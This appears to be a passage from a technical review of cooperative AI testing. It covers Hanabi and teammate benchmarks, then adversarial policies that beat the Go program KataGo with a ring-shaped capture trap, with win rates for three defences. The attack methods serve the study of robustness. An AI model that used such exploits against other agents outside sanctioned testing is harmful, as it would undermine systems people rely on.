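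Hanabi scores are hard to compare across studies because the scoring can differ as well as the partners. In tests by Ramesh and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 in two-player games with its own copies. In tests by Dizdarević and colleagues, it averaged 5.43 with the human proxies, or 9.91 when they described the H-Group conventions to it. A team that lost all its lives kept its points in the first study but scored zero in the second.

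*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested teamwork more broadly, using 18 models and 240 tasks. The best model scored 82.2 out of 100, and models of nearly equal general capability differed by up to 11 points. In most failures, the model had identified the problem but failed to act on it.

None of these tests shows whether practice with varied partners would help the strongest language models. The closest evidence is from Qu and colleagues, who found that small models worked better with unfamiliar partners after training with less helpful ones.

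### Opponents that search for weaknesses

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained only to beat it. They won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and training them took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Yet they lost to human amateurs. Their main method was to get KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then capture it, which KataGo failed to predict. Human experts learned to beat KataGo the same way.

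*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of three defences. The first, already adopted by KataGo's developers, was to add positions from the attack to its training. The second was to train KataGo against a series of nine attackers, each of which had learned to beat the previous version. The third was to build a new Go program with a different kind of neural network. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against each defended program.

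| Defence | New attack's win rate | Search steps per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 version | 91% | 512 |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, another attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| Different neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

All of these settings give the defender at least top human strength. More search often helped the defender. *Beyond the Board* (2024), an account of the same research by the non-profit FAR.AI, reports that one attacker beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 steps but in 27% at 65,536. The attack listed in the table as winning 81% of games won 4% at 4,096 steps. The defences made attacks harder, but none stopped new attacks altogether.

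The nine-round defence resembles training with a growing population of partners. With modest search, each new version of KataGo usually beat the attackers it had trained against but remained vulnerable to the next one, even though most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring-shaped trap. Tseng and colleagues still think that a large enough collection of attacks might work, because defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence.

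Average performance says little about such an opponent. Suppose an agent loses only when a certain pattern appears on the board, and ordinary opponents produce that pattern in one game in 10,000. The agent wins 99.99% of its games, and a test of 1,000 games has about a 90% chance of showing no losses at all. An opponent that has found the pattern and can force it wins every time. In symbols, a test with ordinary strangers estimates the average on the left, while an attacker looks for the minimum on the right:

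Σ_k w_k J(π, π_k)  versus  min_σ J(π, σ)

Here w_k is how common opponent k is, and σ can be any policy the attacker can find. The attacker chooses σ after the agent's policy π is fixed, so the attacker's behaviour doesn't come from a distribution the designer could have sampled in advance. Training for the worst mix of partners, as Villin and colleagues did, raises the minimum only over the partners in the training set.

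An invariance penalty would have the same weakness, since a cue can be reliable with every training opponent just because none of them has learned to exploit it.

These attackers played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how its network would respond to any position. Someone meeting an agent for the first time can't do that, and a cooperative partner has no reason to. But once an attacker has found a weakness, others can copy the attack without repeating the search, and the human experts did this against KataGo. If anyone can play with an agent repeatedly, its designer therefore needs to test it against opponents trained specifically to beat it, as well as with ordinary strangers.
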